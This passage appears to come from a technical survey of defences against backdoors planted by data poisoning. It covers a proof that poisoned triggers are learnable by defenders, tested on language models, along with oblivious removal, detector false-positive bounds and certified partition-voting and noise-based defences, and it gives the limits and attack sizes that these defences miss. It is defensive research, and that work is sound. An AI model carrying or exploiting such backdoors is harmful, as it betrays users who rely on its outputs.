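*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker cannot use data poisoning to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from labelled examples like the attacker's. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The argument assumes that $V$ influences training only through the examples' labels. If a training procedure produces a working backdoor from $m$ examples, a defender who has another $m$ labelled examples can run the same procedure and check when the resulting model misbehaves. That model recognises the trigger about as accurately as the attacker's does.

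Kaneko tested this on language models, not image classifiers. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

The proof applies to dirty-label attacks whose training and test inputs come from the same distribution. It does not cover attacks that optimise the poisoned images, such as Narcissus. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered examples, which defenders usually lack. Under these conditions, cryptography cannot make a poisoned rule impossible to reconstruct, but the proof does not provide a way to obtain the examples.

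How the backdoor enters the model therefore matters. Kaneko cites a result by Christiano and colleagues for the case where an attacker chooses the model's function directly. Under a cryptographic assumption about hiding how programs work, no efficient defence then exists for the general class of reasonably small circuits.

### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The 2022 paper proposed adding random noise to an image several times and averaging the model's answers. This works if the trigger is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen image, so that the model gives the wrong answer on all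 the noisy copies.

Their alternative queries the model far away from the suspect input. They illustrate it with a program $P$ that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

$$P\big(P(x+u)+P(y-u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels out, and each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if $P$ always fails on the original $x+y$.

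The same idea works for a classifier or predictor if the true labels have enough structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for labels close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender queries the model at random inputs, where the backdoor is rarely active, and combines the answers. The result is guaranteed to be almost the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The guarantee assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the defender can test.

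Labels such as "cat" and "truck" have no obvious structure of this kind in terms of pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

### A guaranteed false positive rate

Guarantees for detectors of incoming images require much weaker assumptions, but they cover only one of the two possible errors. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, start with any detector that gives each image a suspicion score. STRIP's entropy, with its sign reversed, would be one example. The defender scores $n$ clean images and sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that the share of them at or below it is

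$$\hat F(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the false positive rate on new clean images is then at most $\alpha$. The square root is a safety margin, because the scores of $n$ images only approximate those of all clean images.

Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean images by default. For $\delta=5\%$ the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a defender who wants a false positive rate of at most 5% has to set the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile, which about seven of the 1,000 clean images will exceed. The true rate will probably be well below 5%.

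Stricter limits quickly become expensive, because $\alpha$ has to be larger than the margin:

| Guaranteed limit on false positives | Clean images needed (at $\delta=5\%$) |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 738 |
| 1% | More than 18,444 |
| 0.01% | More than 184 million |

The last figure is far higher than the roughly 30,000 images needed to test one fixed threshold directly, because the formula's margin has to hold for every possible threshold at once.

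The theorem also assumes that the clean images and future inputs come from the same distribution, so moving a camera from daylight to night could break the guarantee without any attack. The scores must also be continuous, which excludes SCALE-UP's basic score because it has only six possible values.

Xian and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about the triggered images. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the theorem and detect almost nothing. They derive the best possible detector for the case where the defender knows the distributions of clean and triggered images, then approximate it using a network's features. The improvement they report over STRIP, "up to 300%" in AUC, is therefore an experimental result. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, STRIP must have scored a third or less in that comparison, well below chance.

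### Certified defence by partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies a classifier whatever the trigger looks like. The method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each image to a part based only on that image, so inserting a poisoned image affects one part and at most one vote.

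Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 150 votes for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and the rest spread over other classes. Each inserted image can move at most one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead of 110 by two, so 55 insertions can at most tie the vote at 95 to 95. If ties go to "stop sign", the answer cannot change with 55 or fewer inserted images, or 0.11% of a 50,000-image training set. If ties go to "speed limit", the answer is safe only up to 54 insertions.

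Altering an existing image can do more damage than inserting a new one. The altered version may move to a different part, which counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two votes. In the example, the guarantee would cover only 27 altered images.

The guarantee compares how models trained on clean and poisoned data vote on the same image, so it also applies when that image contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. Universal adversarial perturbations and natural backdoors can fool such models.

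Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is well below the numbers of poisoned images in the experiments listed here, although the MNIST limit is above them:

| | Poisoned images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Certified for half of MNIST test images | Over 500 | Over 0.83% |
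| Certified for half of CIFAR-10 test images | 9 | 0.018% |
| Checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% |
| Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% |
| Lowest rate in Abad and colleagues' re-tests, on CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.5% |

An attack that exceeds the certified limit may still fail, because the proof assumes that one poisoned image is enough to fully compromise a model. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for most triggers.

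Splitting the data into more parts adds votes to outweigh those affected by poisoned images, but it also lowers accuracy because each model learns from fewer images. With 250 parts, each model learns from 200 CIFAR-10 images, about 20 per class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that many useful features occur in few training images. A feature found in 100 images would be missing from at least 150 of the 250 parts, so most models could not learn it.

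*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees by using each image to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this method and the one it improves on are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that their models need as few images as possible to learn the task. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data rather than from better voting schemes.

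### Random samples, noise and newer certificates

The partition method treats a slightly altered image as if the attacker had replaced it entirely. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, obtain stronger guarantees against attackers who can make only small changes. They train each model on a random sample of $k$ images and add random noise to those images and to the test image. The sampling leaves out most of the poisoned images, and the noise masks small changes in those that remain.

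If the attacker can move each poisoned image by a distance of at most $\varepsilon_f$ and the test image by at most $\varepsilon_{te}$, one version of their bound for noise of strength $\sigma$ is

$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

Here $\Pr[s]$ is the probability that a sample contains $s$ poisoned images, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No class can gain or lose more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, so the prediction cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than $2\tau$.

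Without noise, every sample that contains a poisoned image is treated as lost. If 10 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each model draws 500 with replacement, the probability of drawing at least one poisoned image is $1-(1-10/50{,}000)^{500}$, or 9.5%. The leading class then needs an advantage of more than 19 percentage points. Adding noise can reduce this requirement, but it also makes the models less accurate.

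Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB, an older defence that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. On MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, RAB could certify nothing useful above a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At 2%, the new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45%, meaning that it classified that share of test images correctly and no permitted attack could change those answers. This is a large improvement over RAB but still a weak result, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be immune to every attack and correct about half the time.

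The permitted changes were also small. On MNIST, the limit was a distance of 1, which allows one black pixel to turn white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That covers the smallest BadNets trigger but not a larger bright patch. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5, while the Checkerboard trigger changes an image by about 2.2. The method also needs 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which takes a lot of computation.

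*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the analysis of partition voting with a method called EnsembleCert. The method uses knowledge of the models' inner workings to calculate how well the ensemble withstands false labels, instead of counting a model as lost after one poisoned image. Its guarantee covers only attackers who change labels and leave the images alone, as in the clean-image attack, and not those who stamp a patch on the training data.
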